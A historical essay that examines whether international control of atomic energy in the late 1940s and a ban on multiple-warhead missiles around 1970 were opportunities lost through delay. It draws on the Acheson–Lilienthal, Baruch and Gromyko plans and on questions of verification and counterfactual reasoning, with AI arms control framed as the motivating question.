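# Arms control opportunities lost through delay: international atomic control, the failure to ban MIRVs, and what they imply for AI

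## What were the two lost opportunities, and how can such a claim be tested?

In arms control, potential enemies agree to limit the weapons they build, test, deploy or use. European powers signed agreements on bullets, poison gas, submarines and aircraft from 1868 onwards, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed many treaties on nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Lamberth and Scharre review this history in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* to ask whether states could restrain military AI. They call arms control the exception when nations compete for weapons.

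Critics especially regret two limits that the superpowers never agreed on. One would have placed atomic energy under international control in the late 1940s. The other, around 1970, would have banned missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads (MIRVs). Critics argue that both limits were achievable for a time but that governments acted too late. This is hard to prove or disprove because the treaties were never made.

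### Atomic energy, 1945–1949

The United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb on 6 August 1945. Wu (1972) reports in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US House of Representatives, that the United States, Britain and Canada declared in November 1945 that atomic energy needed international control, the Soviet Union joined the effort in December, and the new United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) in January 1946 to negotiate such control. In March, a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department, with technical advisers under David Lilienthal, published a plan for an international body that would own and run all dangerous nuclear activities. The financier Bernard Baruch presented an amended version to the UNAEC on 14 June, and the Soviet Union answered with its own proposals five days later. According to the lost-opportunity argument, the chance ended when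 the Soviet Union exploded its own bomb in August 1949, because until then only the United States had finished weapons to give up.

### Multiple warheads, 1967–1972

A warhead is the part of a missile that explodes. Both superpowers mounted nuclear warheads on land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and on submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). Most ICBMs stood in silos, underground shafts with heavy lids that protected them from all but a very close explosion. A weapon is deployed when it enters operational service, after development and testing.

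Early missiles carried one warhead each. In the 1960s American engineers developed the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle (MIRV), which let one missile carry several warheads and send each to its own target. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) recounts that State Department experts proposed a general ban on testing new weapons in January 1967, which would have covered MIRVs without naming them. In 1969 Gerard Smith, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop where they were, with no MIRVs and no anti-ballistic missiles, the interceptors meant to shoot warheads down. By then the United States had begun flight-testing MIRVs. It finished the tests in the summer of 1970, which supposedly ended the chance for a ban.

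The reason lies in verification, the process of judging whether the other side is keeping an agreement. A state can verify by national technical means, which are the satellites, radars and other sensors it uses to observe another country from outside its territory. Or it can ask for on-site inspection, in which the other side admits people to its facilities. Lamberth and Scharre note that the treaties on chemical weapons and on the spread of nuclear weapons provide for inspections, whereas each side relied on its own intelligence for the American–Soviet missile agreements of the 1970s. Radars and satellites could follow a MIRV flight test, but they could not count the warheads inside a missile already in its silo.

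Potter (1977), in *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World*, described the resulting belief that a verifiable ban had been feasible before the United States finished its tests and began deployment, but no longer was. He called this a myth, though he mostly disputed the second half, since he thought a practical ban on land-based MIRVs might still be possible in 1977. So the claim has two parts, that a ban was feasible before a certain date and that it was not feasible afterwards, and a person can accept either without the other.

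### Dates

| | Atomic energy | MIRVs |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal of a limit | November 1945 | January 1967 (inside the US government) |
| First formal offer to the other side | June 1946 | April 1970 |
| First American test | July 1945 | August 1968 |
| First Soviet test | August 1949 | 1973 |
| Deployment | 1945 (US) | 1970 (US); 1974 or 1975 (USSR) |
| End of talks | November 1949 | May 1972 |

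Wu dates the Soviet atomic explosion to 23 September 1949, the day President Truman announced it, but the test took place on 29 August. In 1973, *Time* reported that the US Secretary of Defense had just announced the first successful Soviet MIRV tests. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) puts the first Soviet MIRV deployment in 1974, while *The Origin of MIRV* puts it in 1975. In May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT I agreements, which capped the number of missile launchers but did not restrict MIRVs.

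American deployment was more gradual than the table suggests. The Air Force lowered the first Minuteman III, the ICBM built to carry MIRVs, into a silo at Minot, North Dakota, on 17 April 1970. It handed the first group of missiles to the operating squadron on 19 June, according to *Appendix 3.6 Wing III Chronology* (2016), and placed the first missile on alert on 19 August, according to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *50th Anniversary First Minuteman III Placed on Alert at Minot*. Kieninger's date of 1971 or 1972 for the first deployment is too late.

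Neither closing event marks exactly when the opportunity ended. The MIRV missile was deployed before the test series ended, in the same month that the two governments exchanged their first formal offers. The UNAEC reported on 7 May 1948 that its negotiations had reached a stalemate, almost sixteen months before the Soviet test. The test therefore could not have ended the talks, which had already failed, though it may have ended the hope of reviving them.

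### Why delay can cost more than time

Waiting is often sensible because it does little harm, brings information, and leaves the choice open. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open its option value. Waiting is riskier when the choice may disappear in the meantime.

Suppose a house is for sale at £300,000. It is worth £380,000 if its foundations are sound and £260,000 if they are not, with even odds. A buyer who signs today gains £20,000 on average (half of £80,000 less half of £40,000). A survey would show whether the foundations are sound, but it takes a month. A buyer who waits for the survey and buys only if they are sound gains £40,000 on average, which is £20,000 more than by signing today. But suppose somebody else may buy the house during that month, with probability *p*. The average gain from waiting then falls to £40,000 × (1 − *p*), so if *p* is more than one half, the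 buyer does better to sign today without a survey.

The calculation changes again if the buyer can reverse the purchase. If the seller will take back an unsound house for a £10,000 fee, signing today is worth £35,000 on average, and waiting is worth more only if the risk of losing the house is below one in eight.

States can withdraw from treaties, but they cannot undo a completed series of flight tests. By that reasoning, governments should accept early limits even while they are unsure how much the weapon matters. But this understates the risk of early limits, because a state that withdraws from a treaty can be at a serious disadvantage if the other side has used the time to cheat. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, objected on similar grounds in June 1969, arguing that a moratorium on tests meant trusting an unpredictable adversary without the protections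 of a treaty.

Delay can also create an opportunity. Kieninger describes a 1964 American proposal to freeze strategic weapons, which the Soviet Union, then far behind, rejected because it would have made American superiority permanent. Soviet leaders wanted to reach parity before negotiating, and by 1969 they nearly had. That removed one obstacle to a limit, but in the same years American engineers were creating another by developing MIRVs. An essay in War on the Rocks concludes from the wider history that there is no perfect moment for arms control, and that governments that wait for better relations risk missing the moments when both sides see a benefit. This is a reason to keep trying, but it does not show that the earliest attempt is the most likely to succeed.

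### Four conditions

Deborah Welch Larson's *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* defines a missed opportunity as a situation with at least one alternative that the parties preferred, or would have preferred, to no agreement. It is a good start, but it covers more than delay. In Larson's account states often fail to agree, despite compatible preferences, because their leaders misread each other's motives, and leaders can do that early or late. To say that *delay* lost a treaty is to say something narrower. Four things have to be true:

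1. A limit was available: somebody had worked out terms that would have stopped the weapon.
2. Both governments would have accepted it.
3. Each could have checked that the other was complying.
4. The passage of time, and not a lasting conflict of interests, put the limit out of reach.

They have to be true on the same date. If Washington would have signed only in one year and Moscow only in another, there was no opportunity in either year.

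Availability is the easiest to establish because plans leave written records, though a written plan may never become an offer. Smith's detailed proposal that both sides stop where they were had support inside the government, but Nixon forbade him to submit it to the Soviet Union.

Acceptance is much harder to establish. Historians can follow the American debate almost day by day, but Soviet documents are scarce, which *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) gives as one reason they struggle to judge particular negotiations. Kieninger, who works from American sources, writes that Soviet acceptance of Smith's proposal "remains unknown". The condition is therefore unproven, but it may still be true. Formal offers do not always show what a government would accept, because it may propose terms that it expects the other side to refuse. Private instructions and internal debates are better evidence,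 where records of them survive.

Whether compliance could have been checked depends on the sensors available at the time and on how much doubt a government would tolerate. The Joint Chiefs held in 1967 that even a ban on flight tests would need on-site inspection, while others in Washington, considering the same equipment, thought satellites were enough. Any judgment about whether compliance could have been checked therefore has to specify the standard of proof as well as the technology.

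The condition about time calls for a "what if" comparison, or counterfactual. In *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, Lebow (2000) says that for a counterfactual to be realistic, the imagined change must be plausible and must have a real probability of leading to the outcome in question. In his example, Archduke Franz Ferdinand would probably have escaped the assassination that preceded the First World War if his procession had kept to its planned route through Sarajevo. Whether his survival would have prevented the war needs a separate argument.

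We can test a claim about delay by imagining the same governments acting at a different date. The MIRV case is a fair candidate for an opportunity lost this way. The two sides were preparing to open talks in the autumn of 1968 when Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia, and the meeting fell through. Raymond Garthoff, a diplomat who worked on the American position, has argued that President Johnson and his Secretary of State were prepared to propose a complete ban on MIRVs and anti-ballistic missiles. With only a small change to history, they could have made that offer after one MIRV flight test or a few more. A ban would still have needed Soviet agreement, which is Lebow's second requirement. By contrast, if international control of atomic energy depended on Stalin's government welcoming foreign inspectors in 1946, then delay did not lose it, because that would have taken a different government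 rather than a different date.

However, delay can itself create the conflict of interests that blocks a treaty, because a government close to finishing a weapon has more to give up by accepting a ban than it had two years before. That would still count as a loss through delay. But a government may also go slowly on purpose, because it wants the weapon and talks would get in the way. In that case it would probably have refused an earlier offer too, and its slowness reflects that unwillingness. The dates in the two cases fit either explanation, and only evidence about motives can show which is right.

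### Hindsight

A missed opportunity looks clearer once the harm from missing it is known. The American decision to go ahead with MIRVs looks like an obvious blunder given that, in Podvig's account, the Soviet Union was adding about 500 warheads a year to its ICBM force by the mid-1970s. In 1969, officials had only forecasts. ACDA predicted that the Soviet Union could put up to eight MIRVs on its largest missiles by 1978. Others in the government doubted that Soviet warheads would become accurate enough to threaten American silos in the foreseeable future.

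Psychologists have measured this kind of distortion. Lebow cites Baruch Fischhoff's finding that people who know how events turned out have difficulty recalling that they were ever unsure. Whatever happened usually comes to seem inevitable, which would make people less likely to believe in lost opportunities. But a second bias has the opposite effect. Lebow and Philip Tetlock asked foreign policy experts how inevitable the Cuban missile crisis had been. Some experts also received three points at which events might have gone differently, and some received arguments for why each change was plausible. The more detail the experts had, the more open the outcome seemed to them. Lebow recommends the exercise as a corrective to hindsight, but it can presumably overcorrect. A detailed account of a treaty that nearly happened may persuade readers partly because of its detail.

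Documents written before the outcome was known offer some protection against hindsight. In June 1969, 45 members of Congress warned that the "nuclear genie" would be out of the bottle once MIRV testing was complete. By the time the House Subcommittee on National Security Policy and Scientific Developments held hearings on MIRVs that July and August, 113 members had put their names to resolutions for a moratorium. These records are good evidence that some Americans feared at the time that the chance to stop MIRVs would soon be lost, but they provide no evidence that the Soviet Union would have agreed to a ban.

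Later recollections deserve more suspicion. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote years later in the Time article *A New Approach to Arms Control* that the administration had gone ahead with MIRVs partly because the Soviets ignored its hints about discussing a ban. But Kieninger found that Nixon had denied his negotiators the authority to raise the subject when the two delegations first met in Helsinki in November 1969.

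## How was international control of atomic energy meant to work?

Historians usually call the American plan of March 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), proposed that a United Nations agency called the Atomic Development Authority run all dangerous atomic activities. Five consultants wrote it for Acheson's committee. Their chairman, Lilienthal, headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory that built the bomb, was the main author according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026). The other three were executives of telephone, chemical and electrical companies.

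The plan partly meets the first condition for a lost opportunity, which is that somebody had worked out terms that would have stopped the weapon. Whether these terms would have worked depends on the physics and on how the Authority would have operated.

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, and uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction of this kind. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot make a bomb. To get bomb material, a country can separate out the uranium-235 that makes up almost all the rest, as the United States did in enormous plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. It can also put natural uranium in a reactor, which turns some of the uranium-238 into plutonium, another bomb material, as the United States did at Hanford, in Washington State. Atomic power stations would need much the same materials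 and plants, so a country could go most of the way to a bomb without doing anything that looked military.

### Why inspection alone would fail

In 1945 most people who thought about control assumed that governments would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. The consultants started with the same idea but unanimously gave it up. They still considered inspection vital, but only if other measures first reduced how much there was to inspect.

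Their main reason was the overlap between peaceful and military work. If a country may lawfully run a plutonium reactor for electricity, an inspector learns very little by finding one. He has to track all the plutonium, in a plant whose operators may be trying to deceive him. The consultants cited an estimate that 300 inspectors would be needed at a single diffusion plant, which separates uranium-235 by pumping uranium gas through fine barriers. The inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, and keep track of where a country's scientists were working.

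The consultants also doubted that able people would take such a job. They compared the likely recruits to the squads that had enforced Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. Inspectors who did no research would soon know less than the people they inspected, and they would struggle to find types of factory they didn't know existed.

The consultants also objected to inspection on political grounds. Every visit would cast doubt on a country's good faith in front of its own citizens, and countries that suspected one another would have a motive to start secret programmes. This is the weakest part of the case, because the consultants' own plan also needed foreign geologists and engineers to work inside every country that had uranium. They could only hope that people would resent foreigners running a mine less than foreigners inspecting it.

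### Dangerous and safe activities

The consultants proposed that countries give up certain activities altogether, whatever their purpose, and leave them to the Authority. If anybody else opened a uranium mine, that alone would be a violation, a "red light", and other countries would not need to wait for evidence that the mine's owner wanted a bomb.

An activity counted as dangerous if it solved, or could with small changes solve, one of the main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into useful amounts of plutonium or uranium-235, and building the weapon. The Authority would therefore have a monopoly on uranium mining and refining, plants that separated uranium-235, reactors that made plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. It would have similar but looser control over thorium, a metal that a reactor can turn into bomb material if there is enough uranium to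 start the reactor.

Countries and private firms could do the rest under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine and run small research reactors. With some supervision they could also run power stations, provided these used fuel that was hard to turn into bombs and contained no extra uranium or thorium that could be turned into more fuel. Only dangerous reactors, which the Authority would run, could produce this fuel. They would generate about as much power as the safe ones, so the Authority would have supplied about half the world's atomic electricity. The consultants admitted they had not worked out how an international agency would sell power inside national economies.

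They expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move, and they wanted the Authority to keep redrawing it. This was one reason to give it laboratories, including one for explosives.

### Why control began with ore

Barnard and colleagues wanted the Authority to take charge of uranium and thorium ore first. No bomb was possible without uranium, and geologists believed rich deposits occurred only in special conditions, so there were relatively few places to watch. Controlling all uranium would have been enough in principle, but the consultants added thorium as insurance, because a country that got a substantial amount of uranium past the controls could also use it to turn thorium into bomb material.

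The Authority would own or lease the deposits, run the mines and refineries, and keep the stocks. Its geologists would survey the world continuously. The consultants expected the geologists to need access to fewer places as they ruled areas out, but wanted the Authority to have a permanent right to return. If the Authority suspected a site that it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the country to open the site. The consultants said this idea needed more work, and they did not say what would happen if the country refused.

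The Acheson-Lilienthal Report expected little formal inspection outside the search for ore. The Atomic Development Authority would still own all the fuel it leased out, and its engineers would see what was in a reactor when they came to advise on it.

This part of the plan depended on speed. The consultants wrote that the sooner the Authority controlled the ore, the better the chance of doing without the more burdensome kinds of inspection. They asked only that the scheme hold for a decade or two. They thought that if other materials became dangerous later, adding them to an existing system would be far easier than creating one.

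### What would happen if a country seized a plant

The Authority could not have defended its plants against the country they stood in. The consultants thought a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. They proposed instead to spread the plants and stocks among countries so that none had a large advantage.

If the Authority had plutonium plants in three countries, and one of the three expelled the staff and kept the plutonium, everyone would know at once. The other two could take over the plants on their own soil and start building bombs as well, so the aggressor would be ahead only by whatever it had prepared in secret. Baruch estimated in his speech of 14 June 1946 that a country could make a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, and perhaps much sooner if it had prepared. That interval is a response window, the time a state has to act on another's violation before it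 loses its position. Baruch assumed that no country would start a war with only one bomb, which would lengthen the window somewhat.

The arrangement would have put plutonium plants in countries that had none, possibly years before they could have built their own. Barnard and colleagues accepted this drawback because the existing situation also looked dangerous from abroad. With every plant in the United States, other countries could either trust American intentions or start secret programmes. But even under the arrangement, a country without a plant on its soil would still have depended on others to act on a year's warning.

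### Denaturing

The licensed power stations depended on denaturing, which means mixing bomb material with another form of the same element that spoils it for explosives but leaves it usable as fuel. The two forms are chemically identical, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them. The consultants thought a country that diverted a power reactor's fuel might need two or three years to make a few bombs.

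The government published the plan on 28 March, and newspapers and politicians took up the idea of denaturing with enthusiasm. On 9 April the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) carried a statement by twelve scientists from the bomb project, including Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, who had both signed the original plan. The scientists wrote that denaturing alone could not make a control system safe. A country that wanted to undo it would need one to three years to build separation plants and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, or only some months if it already had the plants. Other countries should not count on even a year unless they could be reasonably sure that no such plants existed.

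Some of this corrected a public misunderstanding, since the consultants had already written that a country could remove the denaturant. But the scientists also weakened the consultants' claim that no known method could make effective explosives from denatured material. They said that in some cases it would still explode, with much less effect. By June, Baruch was telling the UNAEC that the public had overestimated denaturing.

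Later experience supported the idea more for uranium than for plutonium. Most of today's power stations run on uranium with only a few per cent of uranium-235, and nobody can make a practical bomb from it without enriching it further. But in 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium, which contains a good deal of the isotope that was supposed to make plutonium unusable in bombs. A country with leased plutonium fuel would therefore have been closer to a bomb than the consultants thought.

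### The transition

The United States had a monopoly in 1946, and the consultants wanted it to give this up in steps. Acheson's committee described at least four points at which it would have to disclose information:

1. While governments debated the plan, it would release enough theory to show that the plan could work.
2. Once the Authority existed, it would hand over most of the remaining science, but no industrial know-how.
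3. When the Authority was ready to run plants, it would provide the know-how for them.
4. When the Authority took up research on explosives, it would explain how to build the bomb.

Physical control would move in a similar order, from ore to plants to explosives. In the end the United States would have to close or transfer Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos, and give up its uranium, its bomb material and its bombs. The consultants set no dates. They insisted that control of ore come first, because nothing else would work without it, and left most of the remaining timetable to negotiation. The committee stressed that the United States would not have to stop making bombs when it proposed the plan, or even when the Authority opened.

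The committee thought the first disclosure might save a year for a country that could otherwise build a bomb in five, though it doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could move that fast. The consultants would not give a firm estimate. They pointed out that seven leading project scientists had sorted the secrets into groups in December 1945. Everything needed for the first talks was either already public or something these scientists wanted to release, immediately or eventually, even without international control.

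The consultants wrote that if the plan collapsed halfway, the United States would still be in a favourable position because it would have at least its own plants. This was meant to reassure Americans, but a Soviet reader could conclude that during the transition his country would open its mines while the United States kept its bombs.

### What Baruch changed

Baruch kept the Authority, its monopoly on dangerous work and the staged transition to international control. He relaxed the ownership rule a little, asking for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities and allowing different arrangements for different types of ore deposit. His main additions were provisions for punishing violations.

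The consultants had fixed no penalties. They wanted a system that would give warning early enough for other countries to act, alone or together. Baruch told the UNAEC that punishment lay at the heart of the matter. His speech listed five offences for which the treaty should fix penalties:

- possessing or using a bomb illegally
- possessing or separating bomb material illegally
- seizing the Authority's property or plants that it had licensed
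- deliberately obstructing its work
- running dangerous projects without a licence or in breach of one

Baruch also wanted to remove the veto for these offences. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five great powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could block punishment by the Security Council. He argued that no country should be able to use its veto to escape punishment for breaking the treaty.

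Removing the veto would probably have mattered less than its prominence in the speech suggests. To punish a great power for seizing a plutonium plant, other countries would have had to threaten war. Changing the voting rules would not have made such a threat much easier, because countries willing to fight could have done so without a vote.

Baruch was also more definite about the bombs. The United States would stop making them, and dispose of those it had, only after countries had agreed on a control system, put it into effective operation and set up punishments for violations. Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, takes this to mean that the Americans would disarm once the Authority could prevent anyone else from building a bomb. The speech is vaguer, and does not specify who would decide whether the system was effective. Baruch also said that a country giving up a winning weapon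 needed a guarantee against war itself. Taken literally, that would have postponed disarmament indefinitely, but he did not include it in his formal conditions.

The consultants' plan already included inspection, and they had designed it for the case in which a government signed in bad faith. They had also left the United States free to go on making bombs for an unspecified time. Baruch filled gaps that they had deliberately left for negotiation, in ways that suited the United States. Summerscales draws too sharp a contrast in describing the change as one from regulation based on trust to control based on enforcement, and in crediting Baruch with adding mandatory inspection.

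### Gromyko's reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, answered on 19 June with a three-page treaty, *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946). It reversed the order of the American plan. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper account of his speech, countries would ban the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violators severely. Any state could join. A separate proposal dealt with control of peaceful uses.

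This was close to the outlawry that the consultants had rejected. Each government would have policed its own territory, and for the time being nobody would have checked whether it did. According to the newspaper report *Soviet's Proposal*, Gromyko repeated in late July that states should punish violators within their own borders. A few days later, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he denied that he wanted only national action. He said the Security Council should step in and if necessary impose sanctions, but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection. Since he kept the veto, the Soviet Union or the United States could have blocked any Council action against itself.

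The proposal was one-sided because only the United States had bombs to destroy, but it would still have left the Americans ahead. They would have kept their engineers, knowledge and presumably the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and could have built new bombs faster than anybody else could build a first one. The more serious fault was that the Americans would have had no way of knowing whether the Soviets had a programme. They did, and Summerscales notes that it was using information that spies had taken from Los Alamos.

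| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who moves first? | The United States shares some theory; then all countries open their ore to the Authority | The same, with the stages fixed in the treaty or by a method set out in it | The United States, by destroying its bombs |
| Who inspects? | The Authority, mostly in the course of its own work | The Authority | Nobody at first; control comes later |
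| Who punishes? | No fixed penalties; other countries respond to the warning | Penalties fixed in the treaty, with no veto | Each state at home; the Security Council, with the veto |
| When do the American bombs go? | At a stage to be negotiated | After control and punishments are working | Within three months |

### The design in the light of later knowledge

The central technical claim, that every atomic bomb starts with uranium, has held up. The consultants were too confident that nobody would soon reproduce the fusion of light atoms that powers the sun. The United States did so in a hydrogen bomb in 1952. But a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, so controlling uranium would have covered hydrogen bombs too.

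The belief that rich ore was rare proved much less accurate. In 1946 experts knew of only a few good sources, such as the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. By the 1950s, Summerscales writes, prospectors had found so much uranium that control of the mines was no longer workable. A mine outside the Authority would still have been a clear violation, but someone would have had to find it. Even if every government had signed, control of the mines, which was supposed to make the rest of the plan easy, might have begun to fail within ten years.

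The consultants also argued that the whole effort, from mine to bomb, was too large to hide. That was reasonable when separating uranium-235 took a plant the size of Oak Ridge, but they rightly warned that no law of nature required such large plants. Gas centrifuges, which countries adopted decades later, need far less space and electricity and are much easier to hide.

The consultants were partly too pessimistic about inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks plants that countries own themselves, an arrangement the consultants thought hopeless. Its inspectors have instruments that measure nuclear material without destroying it, and satellites and air sampling can reveal nuclear activity from a distance. None of these tools was available in 1946. But a country can still use a lawful programme to get close to a bomb. India, for example, made the plutonium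 for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

International ownership was one of two features of the plan that would have become harder to carry out with time, whatever the governments wanted. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that in the 1940s states controlled atomic technology, operated it in only a few places and did not know its commercial value. The Authority could have taken over the industry while it was still small.

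The other was the count of existing bombs. According to an article published by the IAEA in the 1980s, the American stock was still so small when the UNAEC reported its deadlock that the government could not have hidden a significant number of weapons. Inspectors would have had to estimate from plant records how much bomb material the United States had ever made, with some margin of error. If the margin is 5 per cent, a country that has made enough for 40 bombs could hide two, while one that has made enough for 10,000 could hide 500.

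## Could the United States and the Soviet Union have agreed before the Soviet bomb?

By March 1946, when Acheson's committee published its plan, people close to the atomic project had been urging an approach to the Soviet Union for nearly two years. Some warned that the chance would pass if the American government waited. If they were right, the chance had already passed when talks began at the United Nations, well before the Soviet test of 1949.

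### Bohr's appeals

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943, and the British government told him about the Anglo-American atomic bomb project. He thought that only an agreement among all countries could prevent a nuclear arms race, and that the Allies should start discussing such an agreement before the war ended. He met Prime Minister Winston Churchill in May 1944. In a letter of 22 May, Bohr (1944) warned Churchill that the bomb could change international relations and lead countries to compete. In August he made his case to President Roosevelt.

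*Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) includes parts of the memoranda Bohr had written for the American government. In July 1944 he told Roosevelt that the moment offered unusual possibilities, which the allies might lose by waiting for the end of the war and a finished weapon. In March 1945 he explained that if the Americans raised control only after their preparations were far along, the approach might look like coercion, "in which no great nation can be expected to acquiesce". The memoranda are good evidence for the argument about delay because Bohr wrote them before anyone knew the outcome.

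Bohr proposed that the Americans begin by asking the other allies how they would respond if the physics, already widely known in outline, led to something that required exceptional measures. He did not ask the Americans to hand over designs. He was vague about what would come next, and Zaidi and Dafoe point out that his July memorandum had nothing specific on inspection, stages or raw materials. He did write that control would require openness about industry and military preparations, which was probably the hardest thing to ask of Stalin.

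Roosevelt and Churchill turned Bohr down within weeks. Their 1944 document, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, rejected the idea of telling the world about the project in order to reach an agreement on control, and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities. ("Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the project.)

Roosevelt's advisers probably did not understand the proposal. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944), written by Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science, records a White House meeting on 22 September. Roosevelt wanted to know how far the project had trusted Bohr, and how Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court judge who had arranged the meeting with Bohr, knew anything about it. Bush believed that Bohr wanted to use the bomb to threaten Germany and to have Britain and America control atomic energy after the war, which was almost the opposite of what Bohr had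 written. The next day, according to *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush and General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb programme (the Manhattan Project), agreed that Bohr was unlikely to give away its more secret parts.

Bush worried that working too closely with Britain alone might damage relations with Moscow, but he kept quiet because a British representative was in the room. That same month he and the chemist James Conant advised Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that other countries could catch up within four years and that the United States could not monopolize the world's raw materials. They suggested free exchange of scientific information and international inspection.

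### From the Franck Report to the Moscow conference

In June 1945 James Franck and six other scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory wrote a report to the government. They expected the Soviet Union to build a bomb within a few years, whatever the Americans kept secret, and feared that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would start an arms race and spoil the chances of an agreement. They suggested some controls, such as rationing uranium, but most urgently recommended demonstrating the bomb on uninhabited ground first. A panel of senior scientists that included Oppenheimer advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war, and the government went ahead with the bombing.

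Scientists on the project could also see a case for postponing a demonstration if they expected fast American progress in the meantime and a better chance of agreement later. The case for holding one soon was that delay might create distrust.

At the Potsdam conference in July, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force but did not say it was atomic.

Stimson changed his mind several times. Zaidi and Dafoe trace his views from December 1944, when he wanted a substantial concession in return for atomic information, such as more liberal rule inside the Soviet Union. He had dropped that demand by 11 September 1945, five weeks after Hiroshima, when he sent Truman a memorandum proposing a direct approach to Moscow after talks with the British. Under his plan, all three countries would stop work on atomic weapons, the United States would lock away its existing bombs,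 and the West would share peaceful uses of atomic energy.

Stimson thought Soviet leaders would not take an offer seriously if it came through a large international body, and would grow more suspicious if the Americans went on negotiating while visibly armed with the bomb. He thought the Soviets might take anywhere from four to twenty years to build their own bomb, and he cared more about relations between the two countries at that point than about how soon it came.

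The cabinet discussed the idea on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. Acheson supported a direct approach and James Forrestal, the Navy Secretary, opposed it. Some of those present thought Stimson wanted to give the Soviet Union the bomb. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, they knew little about the subject and Stimson had not been clear. Zaidi and Dafoe also call his bargain ill thought-out, because it included no safeguards or punishments, and suggest that he was free to make an idealistic proposal because he was about to retire.

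Truman didn't take up the direct approach. Public opinion would have made it difficult. In polls that month, about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought other countries would soon build one anyway. He began instead with Britain and Canada. The three countries' declaration of 15 November, which the Soviet Union had no part in drafting, proposed a United Nations commission.

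James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, at first hoped the bomb would help him negotiate the peace with the Soviet Union. When it did not, he turned to cooperation. In December he took to Moscow a plan, based on one by Bush, under which countries would exchange scientific information, then open their facilities to inspection, and finally turn American bombs to peaceful uses. Bush had wanted countries to finish each stage before they began the next. The State Department relaxed this requirement, and Byrnes left key passages about the stages out of the version he presented. Truman was annoyed, and Byrnes had to put them back.

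Stalin agreed to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) on condition that it report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Neither side had yet agreed to any limits.

The historian John Lewis Gaddis thinks that Truman moved too early that autumn and lost bargaining power by publicly committing himself to international control before asking for anything in return. This view is hard to reconcile with the claim that an earlier and more generous offer would have worked, unless generosity would have changed what Stalin wanted.

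### How far the Soviet programme had come

Soviet scientists had been working on a bomb since 1943 in a small laboratory under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. Stalin made the work a crash programme in August 1945, within weeks of Hiroshima.

By then Soviet spies had given Stalin a great deal of information about the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had joined the Manhattan Project with the British team, gave them a description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Stalin decided to copy the American process. That August the Americans also published an official account of the project, the Smyth Report, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. The first edition mentioned that an unexpected by-product had slowed the chain reaction in the Hanford reactors. Groves cut this from the second edition, and Soviet readers who compared the two noticed the omission.

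Soviet intelligence also approached Bohr. In 1945 Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief, sent Stalin a report on the approach, which the Cold War International History Project printed in *CWIHP Bulletin 4* (1994). Bohr's answers in the report mostly kept to what the Americans had already published, although Pavel Sudoplatov, a former intelligence officer, had alleged that Bohr handed over secrets.

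| Date | Diplomacy | Soviet programme |
|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Roosevelt and Churchill reject Bohr's idea | Small laboratory, with help from spies |
| September 1945 | Cabinet debates Stimson's memorandum | Crash programme, one month old |
| June 1946 | Baruch and Gromyko present their plans | Difficulties with the first experimental reactor and with separating uranium |
| December 1946 | UNAEC votes | Experimental reactor starts, 25 December |
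| May 1948 | UNAEC reports stalemate | First reactor for making plutonium starts the next month |
| August 1949 | Talks continue without result | First test |

An early approach would have revealed less than Roosevelt feared, because Stalin already knew through espionage that the project existed. But he also knew that his allies were hiding it from him, so their silence may have hurt relations more than they realised. News of the spying did similar damage in the United States when it broke in February 1946.

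Groves expected the Soviet Union to need about twenty years to build a bomb, because he thought it lacked good uranium, precision industry and enough scientists. But the cost was manageable. Zaidi and Dafoe cite a rough estimate that Soviet output in 1946 was about 14 times the cost of the Manhattan Project, so an equally expensive programme spread over four years would have taken a little under 2 per cent of output a year.

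### The talks at the United Nations

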